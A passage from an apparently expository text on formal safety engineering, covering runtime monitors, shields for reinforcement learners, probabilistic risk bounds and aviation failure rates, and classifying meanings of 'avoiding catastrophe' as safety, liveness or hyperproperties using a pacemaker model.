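A monitor could also correct a mistake instead of halting the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, describe a monitor as a machine that receives the actions a program attempts and passes on a possibly different sequence. They distinguish four kinds, which would do the following if the pacemaker failed to command a pulse at (1, 0):

| Kind of monitor | What it can do | Effect at (1, 0) |
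| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation automaton | halt the program | no pulse, so the patient may die |
| Suppression automaton | halt, or drop single actions | no pulse, so the patient may die |
| Insertion automaton | halt, or add actions | adds the missing command |
| Edit automaton | halt, drop or add actions | adds the missing command |

Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, so that its output always satisfies the requirement, and transparent, so that it preserves the behaviour of a program that already satisfies it. How much a monitor can enforce depends on how strictly one reads "preserves". On the strict reading, the monitor must pass on each action of an acceptable execution before it sees the next one. They prove that all four kinds of monitor then enforce exactly the safety properties, if the program may attempt any sequence of actions. To enforce any other property,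 the monitor would have to change an unacceptable prefix, in case the program stops there, and also leave it unchanged, in case later actions make the execution acceptable.

This theorem covers only sequences of the program's actions, all of which the monitor can block. The patient's executions also contain missed heartbeats, which no monitor can block. The four kinds of monitor are therefore not equally useful to the patient, because only some of them can add a pulse.

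On a looser reading, the output only has to be equivalent to the original sequence. An edit automaton can then enforce any property of finite executions, including many that are not safety properties. It holds back the program's actions until together they satisfy the property, and then releases them. For example, if customers in a market must pay for the apples they take, the automaton holds back the taking of apples until the customer pays, and then lets both actions through as one transaction.

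The monitor gains its extra power by delaying actions, so that power does not help it meet a deadline. If the monitor holds back a pulse at (1, 0) until it has observed more of the execution, the pulse arrives too late. Ligatti and colleagues recommend the strict reading wherever a delay would change what the program does, and they warn that in a real-time system the monitor may not even finish its own computation in time.

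### Shields

A shield uses the winning region to correct a controller's actions. It passes on the controller's action if the next state is sure to be in the winning region, and otherwise replaces it with one that keeps the system there. Bloem and colleagues developed shields for hardware, where a component has to produce an output at every step, so their shield can't halt, delay an output or insert extra steps. It has to guarantee the critical requirements while changing the controller's output as little as possible.

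In one example, a controller operates the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. It must meet three critical requirements: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A real controller may also account for pedestrians, the time of day and the weather, which can make it too complex to verify. The shield checks only the three requirements.

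Bloem and colleagues planted a bug in a controller so that it switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway if the last car left at an unlucky moment. The shield corrects the output when this happens. Their program generated the shield in a fraction of a second, and the simplified shield had 5 one-bit memory cells and 41 logic gates.

After a correction, the shield cannot determine which of the permitted outputs the controller should have produced, so it tracks all the possibilities until later outputs narrow them down. It may change the output for at most k steps in a row, where k is fixed in advance. If the controller makes another mistake during this period, the shield continues to enforce the requirements but may no longer keep its output close to the controller's.

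This example needs no planning ahead, because red for both roads is always permitted. The pacemaker has no action that is always safe, so its shield must act at (1, 0), two misses before a death. In both cases, engineers can verify the shield instead of the controller. The shield is often much smaller, and the same shield works for any controller.

### Shields for systems that learn

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Such a program normally discovers that an action is disastrous by trying it, which is unacceptable if the disaster is a death. Their method has six steps:

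1. Write the safety requirement as an automaton that enters an error state when a violation occurs.
2. Build a coarse, finite model of the environment. It must allow everything that the real environment can do, but may allow more.
3. Combine the two into a safety game. Each state of the game records the state of the automaton and the state of the model.
4. Compute the winning region.
5. While the system runs, keep track of the current state of the game, and allow an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region.
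6. Either give the learner the list of allowed actions before it chooses, or let it choose and replace the action if it is not allowed.

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions. For the pacemaker, the list contains both options in every winning state except (1, 0), where it contains only "command a pulse". A post-posed shield replaces forbidden actions, and it also works with a controller that no longer learns. A learner behind a post-posed shield may keep choosing forbidden actions, since the shield always corrects them. Penalizing the learner for each correction doesn't guarantee that it will stop, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

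Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The learner must find out how to run the tank with as little energy as possible. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield does not let the learner open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the highest rate with no outflow would fill the tank. The shield also makes sure the valve is open when the level falls below 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain before a closed valve may open again.

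They also prove that such a shield never blocks an action unnecessarily. For every action it blocks, the coarse model allows some environment in which that action could lead to a violation, whatever the learner did afterwards. A coarser model therefore leads to more blocking. If the engineers knew only that the inflow was at most 3 litres per second, the shield would have to keep the valve closed above 90 litres instead of 93, and the learner could never try the levels in between.

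*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares learners with and without shields in two small grid worlds. In one, the learner has to cross slippery ground to a goal without touching lava, and in the other it has to avoid an adversary. A program computes the shield once, before training. The experiments vary how high the probability of ever touching the lava or being caught must be before the shield intervenes, and average five training runs for each setting. In the world with the adversary, the shield guards against the adversary's worst possible moves, so the learner can concentrate on its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error. Shields can therefore make learning easier as well as restrict it. But the software generates the shield's model from the grid world itself, so the model fits its environment far better than a model of a human heart could.

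### What a shield assumes

The guarantee depends on the shield receiving the current state. Suppose the pacemaker's sensor reports c one tick late. A reading of 0 with no pulse pending may then mean that c has already risen to 1, so the shield has to command a pulse at that reading too. The patient is still safe, but the pacemaker stimulates a heart that may be beating normally. If the shield doesn't account for the delay, it may let the system enter (2, 0).

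A shield also has to recognise every action that matters. Schneider notes that a monitor meant to stop a program from sending messages has to know every way the program can send one, and some of these may be hard to find. Ligatti and colleagues add that a monitor is useless against a program that can reach a device directly or tamper with the monitor. Researchers have studied some of these problems, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on shields for learners that see only part of the state or act in environments with unknown dynamics.

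The model of the environment must be sound, meaning that it leaves out nothing that can happen. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something that the model rules out, the game counts as won for the controller from then on, and the shield no longer has to prevent anything. The patient's model contains no failed pulses, so if a pulse fails at (2, 1), the patient can die even though the shield has worked as designed. If the model is changed to allow any number of failed pulses in a row, every state is lost, and engineers can at best bound the probability of death.

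Finally, a safe action must always be available, which requires the system to start in the winning region. For the pacemaker, this depends on how quickly a pulse takes effect. If it took one tick longer, a command at (1, 0) would come too late, and the pacemaker would have to command a pulse at c = 0, before the heart had missed at all. If it took two ticks longer, the heart could miss three times before the first pulse worked. The initial state would then be outside the winning region, and no shield could guarantee the patient's survival.

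Requirements can also conflict. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, considers a robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge. It must not push anyone off the bridge, and if people have fallen into the water, it should rescue them before they drown. Dargasz treats the prohibition as a constraint that a shield can enforce and the rescue as a task the robot has to learn.

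"Nobody drowns" would also be a safety property, because rescue has a deadline. Suppose people drown after ten steps in the water. A shield could guarantee their survival only by keeping the robot within ten steps of everywhere somebody might fall in, which could make the delivery impossible. Even that would not be enough if two people could fall in far apart at the same moment.

Sometimes the robot can reach a drowning person only by pushing somebody else off the bridge. It then can't meet both the duty to rescue and the duty not to push anyone, so a shield built to enforce both has no safe action to allow. In Dargasz's approach, the robot learns which duty takes priority from corrections by a "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system. If the robot learns to put rescue first, it may push one person into the water to save another.

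## What if the risk of death cannot be zero?

A pacemaker whose pulses sometimes fail cannot guarantee survival if nothing limits how many fail in a row, but its engineers may still be able to show that death is very unlikely. For that they need a model with probabilities. Suppose that the heart misses at 1 tick in 100 whenever no pulse makes it beat, that 1 pulse in 1,000 fails, and that all these events are independent. (The numbers are invented.) The pacemaker follows the same rule as before, commanding a pulse only when c = 1 and none is pending. From (0, 0), the quickest death takes three ticks:

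| Transition | What has to happen | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | the heart misses | 1/100 |
| (1, 0) to (2, 1) | the heart misses again while the pacemaker commands a pulse | 1/100 |
| (2, 1) to (3, 0) | the pulse fails and the heart misses | 1/1,000 × 1/100 |

Multiplying these gives 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

The engineers can replace "the patient never dies" with "the patient dies with probability at most p". A single death violates the first requirement but is compatible with the second for any p above 0. Likewise, a patient can live a long life with an unsafe pacemaker. A probability bound applies to all the executions together, weighted by how likely they are, so it resembles a hyperproperty, which the next section covers.

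### The aviation figure

The best-known bound of this kind is also one in a billion. It appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves airliner designs in the United States. The guidance covers failure conditions, which are particular ways for an aircraft's systems to fail. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its average probability should be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. A less severe class, "hazardous", can include fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the crew, and its limit is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

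The figure dates from the certification of Concorde. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. All catastrophic system failures together should therefore stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking that total directly was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one 10⁻⁹ per hour.

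So the limit applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. In 100,000 flight hours, a long life for an airliner, one condition at the limit carries a risk of 100,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A hundred such conditions carry a risk of about 1 in 100. A fleet of 1,000 such aircraft flies 100 million hours, and a single condition at the limit then has an almost 10% chance of occurring at least once. That fits poorly with the FAA's definition in words, under which nobody should expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. The FAA adds that the numbers are not goals for accident rates, and that aircraft designed with them have been acceptably safe in service.

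The yearly risk of death depends on the length of a tick as well as the risk per tick. The pacemaker's risk is about 10⁻⁹ per tick. If a tick is a second, a year contains 31.5 million ticks, and the patient's risk of death is about 3% a year.

### Surviving for ever

The hazard at a step is the probability of dying at that step, given survival until then. If the hazard is a constant h > 0, the probability of surviving n steps is (1 − h)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, however small h is. At a hazard of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 693 million hours, or 79,000 years. Over unlimited time the probability of death is 1, so the system violates "the probability of ever causing a death is at most p" for every p below 1.

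Let the hazards be h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, all less than 1. The probability of surviving forever is positive if and only if the hazards fall fast enough for their sum to be finite.

- **If the sum is finite, survival is possible.** The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the probability of survival is at least 1 − (h₁ + h₂ + …). This settles the matter if the sum is below 1. If it is larger, the same argument applies from some later step onwards, once the remaining hazards add up to less than 1, and the patient has a positive chance of getting that far.
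- **If the sum is infinite, death is certain.** Since 1 − h is never more than e⁻ʰ, the probability of surviving N steps is at most e raised to the power −(h₁ + … + h_N), which approaches 0.

For example, hazards of 10⁻³/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, add up to 10⁻³, which leaves a 99.9% chance of surviving for ever. Hazards of 10⁻³/n also fall towards zero, but their sum is infinite.

| Hazard in year n | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Survives for ever |
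| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 90.5% | 36.8% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻³/n | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0 |
| 10⁻³/2ⁿ | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

With a hazard of 10⁻³/n, the chance of survival would take more than 10³⁰⁰ years to fall to one half. Death can therefore be certain in the long run while the risk is very low over any period that people care about. A bound on the risk for a stated period is usually more informative than a claim about all time.

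A bound on the total probability of death requires either a time horizon or an argument that the hazard falls fast enough. A time horizon is the easy case, because an airliner, for example, has no further risk of crashing once it is scrapped. A limit on risk per hour or per action, such as the harm bounds some researchers propose for AI agents, does not bound the total risk unless the number of hours or actions is also limited.

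### Safety and liveness for systems with probabilities

If single executions can no longer violate the requirement, safety and liveness must be defined over something else. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) uses the tree of all possible executions. Its root is the initial state, each state branches into its possible successors, and each branch is labelled with its probability. A property is a set of infinite trees, and the counterpart of a finite prefix is a tree cut off at some depth.

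The definitions then carry over almost word for word. P is a safety property if every tree that violates P has a finite part whose every continuation also violates P, and a liveness property if every finite tree has some continuation that satisfies P. The decomposition theorem and its proof also carry over to trees.

Katoen and colleagues also prove that the safety properties are exactly those that have only finite counterexamples, and that the liveness properties are exactly those that have no finite counterexamples. A finite counterexample to a bound is usually a set of paths, not a single path. For example, suppose the pacemaker patient's probability of ever dying must be at most 10⁻⁹. The three-tick death has a probability of 10⁻⁹, so it doesn't violate the bound on its own. But the heart could also beat once, with probability 0.99, and then go through the same three ticks. Together,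 the two paths have a probability of 1.99 × 10⁻⁹, which exceeds the bound.

Nobody can collect this evidence by watching one patient, because the tree is part of the model and a patient follows only one path through it. A finite counterexample of this kind shows that the model violates the bound, whereas an observer can directly see a finite prefix that violates "nobody dies".

### "At most" and "less than"

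"The probability of death is at most p" is a safety property, but "the probability of death is less than p" is not. Katoen and colleagues show this with a small system that can be described as a disease. Each year, a patient who is still ill dies with probability 0.4, recovers for good with probability 0.4, and stays ill with probability 0.2.

| Years | Probability of having died | Probability of still being ill |
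| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.496 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.4992 | 0.0016 |

The probability of having died approaches 0.5 but stays below it after any finite number of years. The probability of ever dying is exactly 0.5, so the disease violates "less than 0.5". No finite part of the tree reveals the violation, because the tree could continue with everyone who is still ill recovering, which would keep the total below 0.5. By contrast, the first three years are enough to refute "at most 0.49".

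The probability of ever dying is the limit of the probability of dying within n steps, which never decreases as n grows. If the limit is greater than p, the probability of dying within n steps is already greater than p at some finite n, but if the limit equals p, that probability may stay below p at every finite n.

The difference between "at most" and "less than" matters little in practice for a bound such as 0.5, since nobody knows a real probability so exactly. It matters more for the claim that a patient, or a species, has some chance of surviving forever. That claim requires the probability of death to be less than 1, so it is not a safety property. A constant positive hazard violates it, but after any finite time some chance of survival remains, and the hazards might be zero from then on. A finite list of hazards therefore cannot show whether their infinite sum is finite.

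| Requirement (p between 0 and 1) | Class |
| --- | --- |
| The probability of ever dying is at most p | safety |
| The probability of ever dying is less than p | neither |
| Survival for ever has a positive probability | neither |
| A pulse becomes pending at some point with probability at least p | liveness |
| The probability of dying within 100,000 hours is less than p | safety |

The last row shows another benefit of a time horizon. When the tree is cut off at 100,000 hours, it still contains everything the requirement depends on, so it doesn't matter whether the bound is "at most" or "less than".

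Requiring the probability of death to be 0 is equivalent to the original requirement that no execution the model allows reaches a fatal state, because any path to a death is finite and so has a positive probability. But the claim that something eventually happens with probability 1 is weaker than the claim that it happens in every execution. Without a pacemaker, for example, the patient in this model dies with probability 1, yet the model still allows an execution in which the heart beats at every tick.

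All this applies only to systems in which every choice has a probability. Other systems mix probabilities with open choices, such as a pacemaker whose engineers have not yet fixed a rule. Katoen and colleagues leave those systems to future work.

### Giving each execution a score

*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) also goes beyond yes-or-no properties, but without using probabilities. It lets a property assign a value to each execution, such as a cost or a response time. A property is safe if every false claim that an execution's value is at least v can be refuted from a finite prefix of that execution, however it continues. When the only values are 0 and 1, this is the ordinary definition of a safety property.

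One of their examples scores an execution by when it first goes wrong. For the patient, the score is 1 if the patient never dies, and 1 − 2⁻ᵏ if the first fatal state is the k-th state of the execution. The fatal execution (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), … has k = 4 and a score of 0.9375. A claim about the score is therefore a claim about a period of time. For example, a score of at least 0.999 means that the patient is alive in each of the first nine states, so a death in any of them refutes the claim.

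Upper bounds on this score can also be refuted. If the patient is alive after 20 states, the score lies between 1 − 2⁻²⁰ and 1, whatever happens later, which disproves any claim that it is at most 0.99. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor with finitely many states can track such a score to any accuracy. However, the monitor can stop after 20 states only because the score gives later deaths almost no weight. A death at the thirtieth state barely changes the score, though it is just as bad for the patient. With a slower discount, deaths still lose almost all their weight eventually, but later.

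By contrast, Henzinger and colleagues show that no finite prefix can refute a claim about the average response time of an infinite execution. This holds whether the claim is "at least v" or "at most v", because the rest of the execution can move the average to any value. The same is true of claims about the long-run number of deaths per hour. A hospital with many deaths in its first century could still have a long-run rate of zero if nobody died there afterwards.

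*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the values lie on a single scale, as numbers do, a score is safe exactly when "the value is at least v" is an ordinary safety property for every v. The paper also shows how a computer can classify a score that a finite automaton computes from numbers on its transitions. Such a score is safe if it equals the lowest safe score that is never below it, but for long-run averages no algorithm can make that comparison in general. The paper therefore reduces the question to whether a related automaton gives every execution the same score, which an algorithm can decide. The tool in *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (2025) carries out these checks.

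### The limit of testing

Engineers can compute a bound on the risk from a model, or they can run the system many times and count the failures. Counting failures doesn't require a theory of why the system fails, but it can't establish very small probabilities.

Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability q. The chance of no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. When no trial fails, the 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5%, since any higher failure rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, which is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%.

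To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour in this way, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without the failure. A single aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would take 342. The design and the conditions of use would have to stay the same throughout, or the early hours would be weak evidence about the later ones. Testing is much better at exposing bad systems than at confirming excellent ones. If the true rate were one failure in 1,000 hours, 3,000 hours of testing would produce at least one failure 95% of the time.

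A calculation can reach much smaller numbers by multiplying the probabilities of separate events. Testing 3,000 pulses without a failure supports the figure of 1 in 1,000 for the pacemaker, and a few days of recordings would give a fair estimate of how often the heart misses. The product is one in a billion, although nobody has observed anything close to a billion ticks. This figure depends on the assumption that the events are independent. If the same damaged tissue made the heart miss and also blocked pulses, so that 1 pulse in 10 failed after two misses, the risk would be 10⁻⁷ per tick, a hundred times the calculated figure. Testers could discover this by looking only at pulses that follow two misses. These occur at about 1 tick in 10,000, so collecting 3,000 of them would take 30 million ticks, or about a year of one patient's heartbeats.

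The FAA is similarly cautious about calculated probabilities in its guidance. Applicants have to study whether a fire, a burst tyre or a shared design error could disable several supposedly independent parts at once. They must also assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

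Doubt about the model also limits how low a risk anyone can reasonably claim. Suppose engineers calculate a rate of 10⁻⁹, but think there is a 1% chance they have overlooked a dependence and the true rate is 10⁻⁶. Their overall estimate should be 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. If a redesign lowers the calculated rate to 10⁻¹² but doesn't reduce the doubt, the estimate falls only to about 10⁻⁸. At that point, checking the assumptions is more useful than lowering the calculated rate further.

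For very rare catastrophes, the record of past years is a weak substitute for a model. If a kind of catastrophe has not happened in 100 years, and each year counts as an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 100 years is about 95%, so a century without a catastrophe can't rule out, at this level of confidence, a 95% chance of one in the next century. The record is even weaker evidence about the risk of human extinction, because anyone alive to check it will find no past extinctions, however high the risk was. A small bound on such a risk has to come from a model, and people can test only the model's parts.

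## Which meanings of "avoiding catastrophe" are not safety properties?

"No human ever dies" is a safety property, but no realistic system satisfies it, because people die whatever machines do. People who want a system to avoid catastrophe usually mean something more modest. They may want humanity to recover from every disaster or to keep its long-term prospects. They may want death rates to stay low, the system itself to kill nobody, or people not to lose control slowly without any single disaster. In their most natural wordings, none of these requirements is a safety property, though slight rewording often produces one.

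### Recovery after a collapse

Consider a society with three states, in which each step takes a year:

| State | Possible next states |
| --- | --- |
| flourishing | flourishing, collapsed |
| collapsed | collapsed, flourishing, extinct |
| extinct | extinct |

In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom separates endurable risks, whose damage people can recover from or cope with, from terminal ones, which annihilate people or cripple them irreversibly. A requirement that tolerates endurable damage is that a recovery follow every collapse:

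G (collapsed → F flourishing)

This is a liveness property because any finite prefix can be extended to satisfy it by repeating "flourishing" forever. A society that has been in ruins for a thousand years has not violated the requirement, since it may still recover.

The definition of liveness allows this continuation even after extinction, although the table rules it out. If only executions that follow the table count, a prefix that ends in extinction refutes the requirement, but no prefix refutes it for a society that stays collapsed for ever. Relative to the table, the requirement combines the safety property "no extinction" with the liveness property "no collapse lasts for ever", and is itself neither safety nor liveness. If the society can't go extinct, so that recovery always stays possible, the requirement is a liveness property relative to the table as well.

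The wording also permits any number of collapses, including one that lasts a million years. Adding a deadline rules out such a long collapse. "Every collapse ends within 100 years" is a bounded response requirement and therefore a safety property, but a society that recovers in year 101 violates it.

### Keeping recovery possible

A weaker requirement is that recovery always remain possible, whether or not it happens. This is close to Bostrom's concept of existential risk, which he defines in *Existential Risk* as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or that its potential to develop in desirable ways will suffer "permanent and drastic destruction". Life can survive and still lose that potential. Bostrom lists a lifetime prison sentence beside death among the terminal outcomes for a single person.

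Under Critch's narrower meaning, which covers only extinction, avoiding catastrophe is a safety property. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* explains that he calls the other large-scale dangers "societal-scale risks". Bostrom's meaning is harder to classify because whether humanity has lost its potential depends on what could still happen. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly reserves its strictest category of lost control over AI for harms from which no later action would let society recover.

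Expressing "could still happen" takes a branching-time logic, which describes the tree of all possible futures instead of a single execution. Computation tree logic (CTL) puts one of two letters in front of the temporal operators: A means "on every path from here" and E means "on at least one path from here". The requirement that recovery always remain possible is then

AG EF flourishing

"Avoiding catastrophe" can mean that from every reachable state, at least one path leads to a flourishing state. This is not a safety property, because it depends on which paths are available from each state, and a safety property is about single sequences. *Formal Specification* (Tripakis, 2019) gives "it is possible to recover from any fault" as an example of a requirement that is not about single sequences. *Temporal Properties* (Fredrikson) notes that a formula of this form has no equivalent in linear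 temporal logic, which uses the operators G, F and U.

Two societies show why. A resilient society can move freely between flourishing and collapse and never goes extinct, so it satisfies AG EF flourishing. A stuck society flourishes for one year, collapses and stays collapsed, so it violates the formula. Its only execution is

flourishing, collapsed, collapsed, collapsed, …

The resilient society could also go through this same sequence. If the requirement were a set of acceptable executions, the set would have to include this sequence, because the resilient society satisfies the requirement. The stuck society would then satisfy the requirement too, but it does not.

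A rule that restricts what a system can do preserves any property of single executions that the system already had, but it can make an AG EF property false. For example, if a government decides never to rebuild, the resilient society becomes the stuck one, even though no new event has become possible. Anyone who uses this wording therefore has to specify which choices still count as open.

Possibility is also a weak requirement. In the pacemaker model, EF (c = 0) is true at (2, 0) because the heart may beat at the next tick, although no pacemaker can guarantee that it will. EF requires only one favorable behavior of the environment, whereas a safety game requires the system to succeed whatever the environment does.

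A model checker can verify AG EF flourishing by working backwards from the flourishing states to find every state with a path to one of them. It then checks that every reachable state is in this set. In a fixed model, the requirement amounts to the invariant that the system never enters a state from which it cannot reach flourishing. If the system loses this potential, it does so at a definite step, but an observer without the model may see nothing unusual at that step.

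Deciding whether a loss is "drastic" requires measuring how much was lost. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord that humanity's potential is worth as much as the best future still open to it. An existential catastrophe then happens when the best remaining future is worth only a small fraction of the best one previously open. Ord deliberately leaves the exact definition open. On this suggestion, every loss of potential is permanent, because any future that is open later was already open earlier.

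Greaves (2023) considers whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The two differ greatly if, for example, the chance of a recovery falls from 90% to one in a million. The best future still possible is as good as before, but almost all the expected value is lost. A limit on lost expected value needs a model with probabilities, as do the bounds on the risk of death.

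### Safety and liveness for trees of futures

*Safety and Liveness in Branching Time* (Manolios and Trefler, 2001) extended Alpern and Schneider's definitions from sequences to trees. Katoen and colleagues later took inspiration from it for their work on trees with probabilities.

A sequence has only one kind of unfinished version, a finite prefix. A tree has two. One can cut every branch at or before some fixed depth, or leave at least one branch unfinished while others run on for ever. Each kind of cut gives its own definitions of safety and liveness, so there are four classes:

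| Formula | In words | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AG alive | nobody dies in any future | universally safe |
| EG alive | there is a future in which nobody ever dies | existentially safe |
| AF rescued | rescue comes in every future | universally live |
| EF rescued | there is a future in which rescue comes | existentially live |

If a universally safe property fails, a verifier can refute it by examining the tree down to some finite depth. To refute EG alive, the verifier has to follow every branch to its first death. If each state has finitely many successors, these first deaths all lie within some finite depth. If some state has infinitely many successors, the first deaths can lie at ever greater depths on different branches, so no finite depth is enough.

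A property is universally live if every tree of finite depth has a continuation that satisfies it. It is existentially live if this is true even when only one branch is unfinished. AG EF flourishing is universally live, because every branch cut at a finite depth could go on to a recovery. It is not existentially live, because if one branch is already an endless collapse with no side branches, nothing added elsewhere can make recovery possible on it. By the same reasoning, "a recovery follows every collapse, in every future" is universally live but not existentially live.

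In *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (2003), Manolios and Trefler show that three versions of the decomposition theorem hold for trees. Every property of trees can be written as the intersection of a universally safe and a universally live property, an existentially safe and an existentially live property, or an existentially safe and a universally live property. The remaining combination, universally safe with existentially live, fails for AF rescued. Any finite tree can be extended so that every branch reaches rescue, so the only universally safe property that contains AF rescued is the trivial one that every tree has. The liveness part would then have to be AF rescued itself, which is not existentially live.

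### Limits on the death rate

Some people die in any case, so a hospital or a government may prefer to limit how many. Let D(n) be the number of deaths in the first n years. If the limit is a long-run average of 100 deaths a year, any excess of D(n)/n over 100 must shrink to zero as n grows. This is a liveness property because, as with other long-run averages, no finite record can refute it.

The same is true of the opposite requirement, that the long-run rate exceed 100. Manolios and Trefler discuss two similar properties from Martin Rem, that a symbol occurs finitely often in a sequence and that it occurs infinitely often. Both are liveness properties. If each occurrence of the symbol stands for a person killed by a machine, the requirement that the machine kill only finitely many people is compatible with any record of deaths so far.

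"At most 100 deaths in any one year" is a safety property, because a year with 101 deaths refutes it. It is stricter than a long-run rate of at most 100 deaths a year, because a good year can't make up for a bad one. A limit on the running total allows some fluctuation and is still a safety property. For example, if D(n) is the number of deaths in the first n years, then D(n) ≤ 100n + 50 for every n allows the total to exceed 100n by up to 50. This guarantees a long-run rate of at most 100 a year, because 50/n approaches zero as n grows.

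| Deaths | At most 100 in any year | D(n) ≤ 100n + 50 | Long-run rate at most 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 and 80 in alternate years | false after year 1 | true | true |
| 120 every year | false after year 1 | false after year 3 | false, but no finite record shows it |
| 1,000 in year 1, then none | false after year 1 | false after year 1 | true |

None of these limits depends on why people die. A hospital could exceed its limit because of an earthquake, even if it did nothing wrong, and a hospital that killed ten patients a year by mistake could stay within its limit.

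### Deaths that the system caused

"The system causes no death" is closer to what most people would demand of a machine. On a common view of causation, the machine caused a death if the person would otherwise have lived. To decide this, we must compare two executions in the same circumstances, one with the machine and one without. In the pacemaker model, the circumstances are whether the heart would beat unaided at each tick. The same fatal execution can be acceptable in one system and unacceptable in another, depending on whether the person would have lived without the machine, so no set of acceptable executions captures the requirement.

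Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) provides the theory for such requirements. A property is a set of executions, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of executions, each containing all the executions of a system that meets the requirement. The paper's main examples come from computer security. One is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users see. Checking it means comparing an execution with one that lacks those commands. A comparison with and without a pacemaker has the same form.

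Let H be a hyperproperty, T a system's set of executions and M a finite set of finite prefixes. Write M ≤ T if every prefix in M begins some execution in T. H is a safety hyperproperty, or hypersafety for short, if

∀T ∉ H: ∃M ≤ T: ∀T′: M ≤ T′ ⇒ T′ ∉ H

Every system that violates H thus has a finite set of finite prefixes such that any system containing them also violates H. If k prefixes are always enough, H is k-safety. H is hyperliveness if, for every M, some system T in H has M ≤ T. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety part and a hyperliveness part. As with safety and liveness, the hypersafety sets are the closed sets of a topology and the hyperliveness sets are the dense ones.

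The class of a causation requirement depends on what "would otherwise have lived" means.

**Nobody dies earlier than without the system.** This is a 2-safety requirement. Suppose a badly timed pulse can stop a heart that would have kept beating. With the device, c runs 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, and without it, c stays at 0. These two five-state prefixes refute the requirement, whatever happens later.

**Nobody dies who would otherwise never have died.** This is hyperliveness, because a person who dies in the execution with the system could still die later in the execution without it. It is also useless, because everyone dies eventually, so in a realistic model even a machine that kills people satisfies it. Adding a time bound fixes this, and the resulting property, "nobody dies who would otherwise have lived at least another year", is 2-safety.

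**Every death could also have happened without the machine.** This meaning applies when circumstances do not fully determine what happens without the machine. For each death, there must be at least one execution without the machine in which the person is also dead by then. This requirement is hyperliveness, because such an execution may exist even if nobody has observed it. It is not hypersafety. Clarkson and Schneider prove that removing executions never violates a hypersafety requirement, but this requirement is violated if a death remains and every matching execution without the machine is removed.

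**Deaths are no more frequent on average with the system.** A limit on an average over all executions is also hyperliveness, because further executions can always bring the average down. Clarkson and Schneider show this for mean response times.

AG EF flourishing, which requires that flourishing be reachable from every state the system can reach, is also hyperliveness, because every finite run observed so far could continue to a recovery. Finite observations can show that a system allows a behavior but not that it rules one out, so they can never show that recovery is impossible.

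A verifier can check a 2-safety requirement with ordinary tools. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a k-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to a safety property of k copies running side by side. In the pacemaker example, one copy has the device, the other doesn't, and both hearts face the same circumstances. The condition "c with the device is at most c without it" is an inductive invariant of the pair in the original model, where pulses do no harm. An unaided beat sets both living patients' counts to 0. A miss adds 1 to the count without the device and at most 1 to the count with it, until the count without it reaches 3 and stays there. The patient with the device therefore never dies first.

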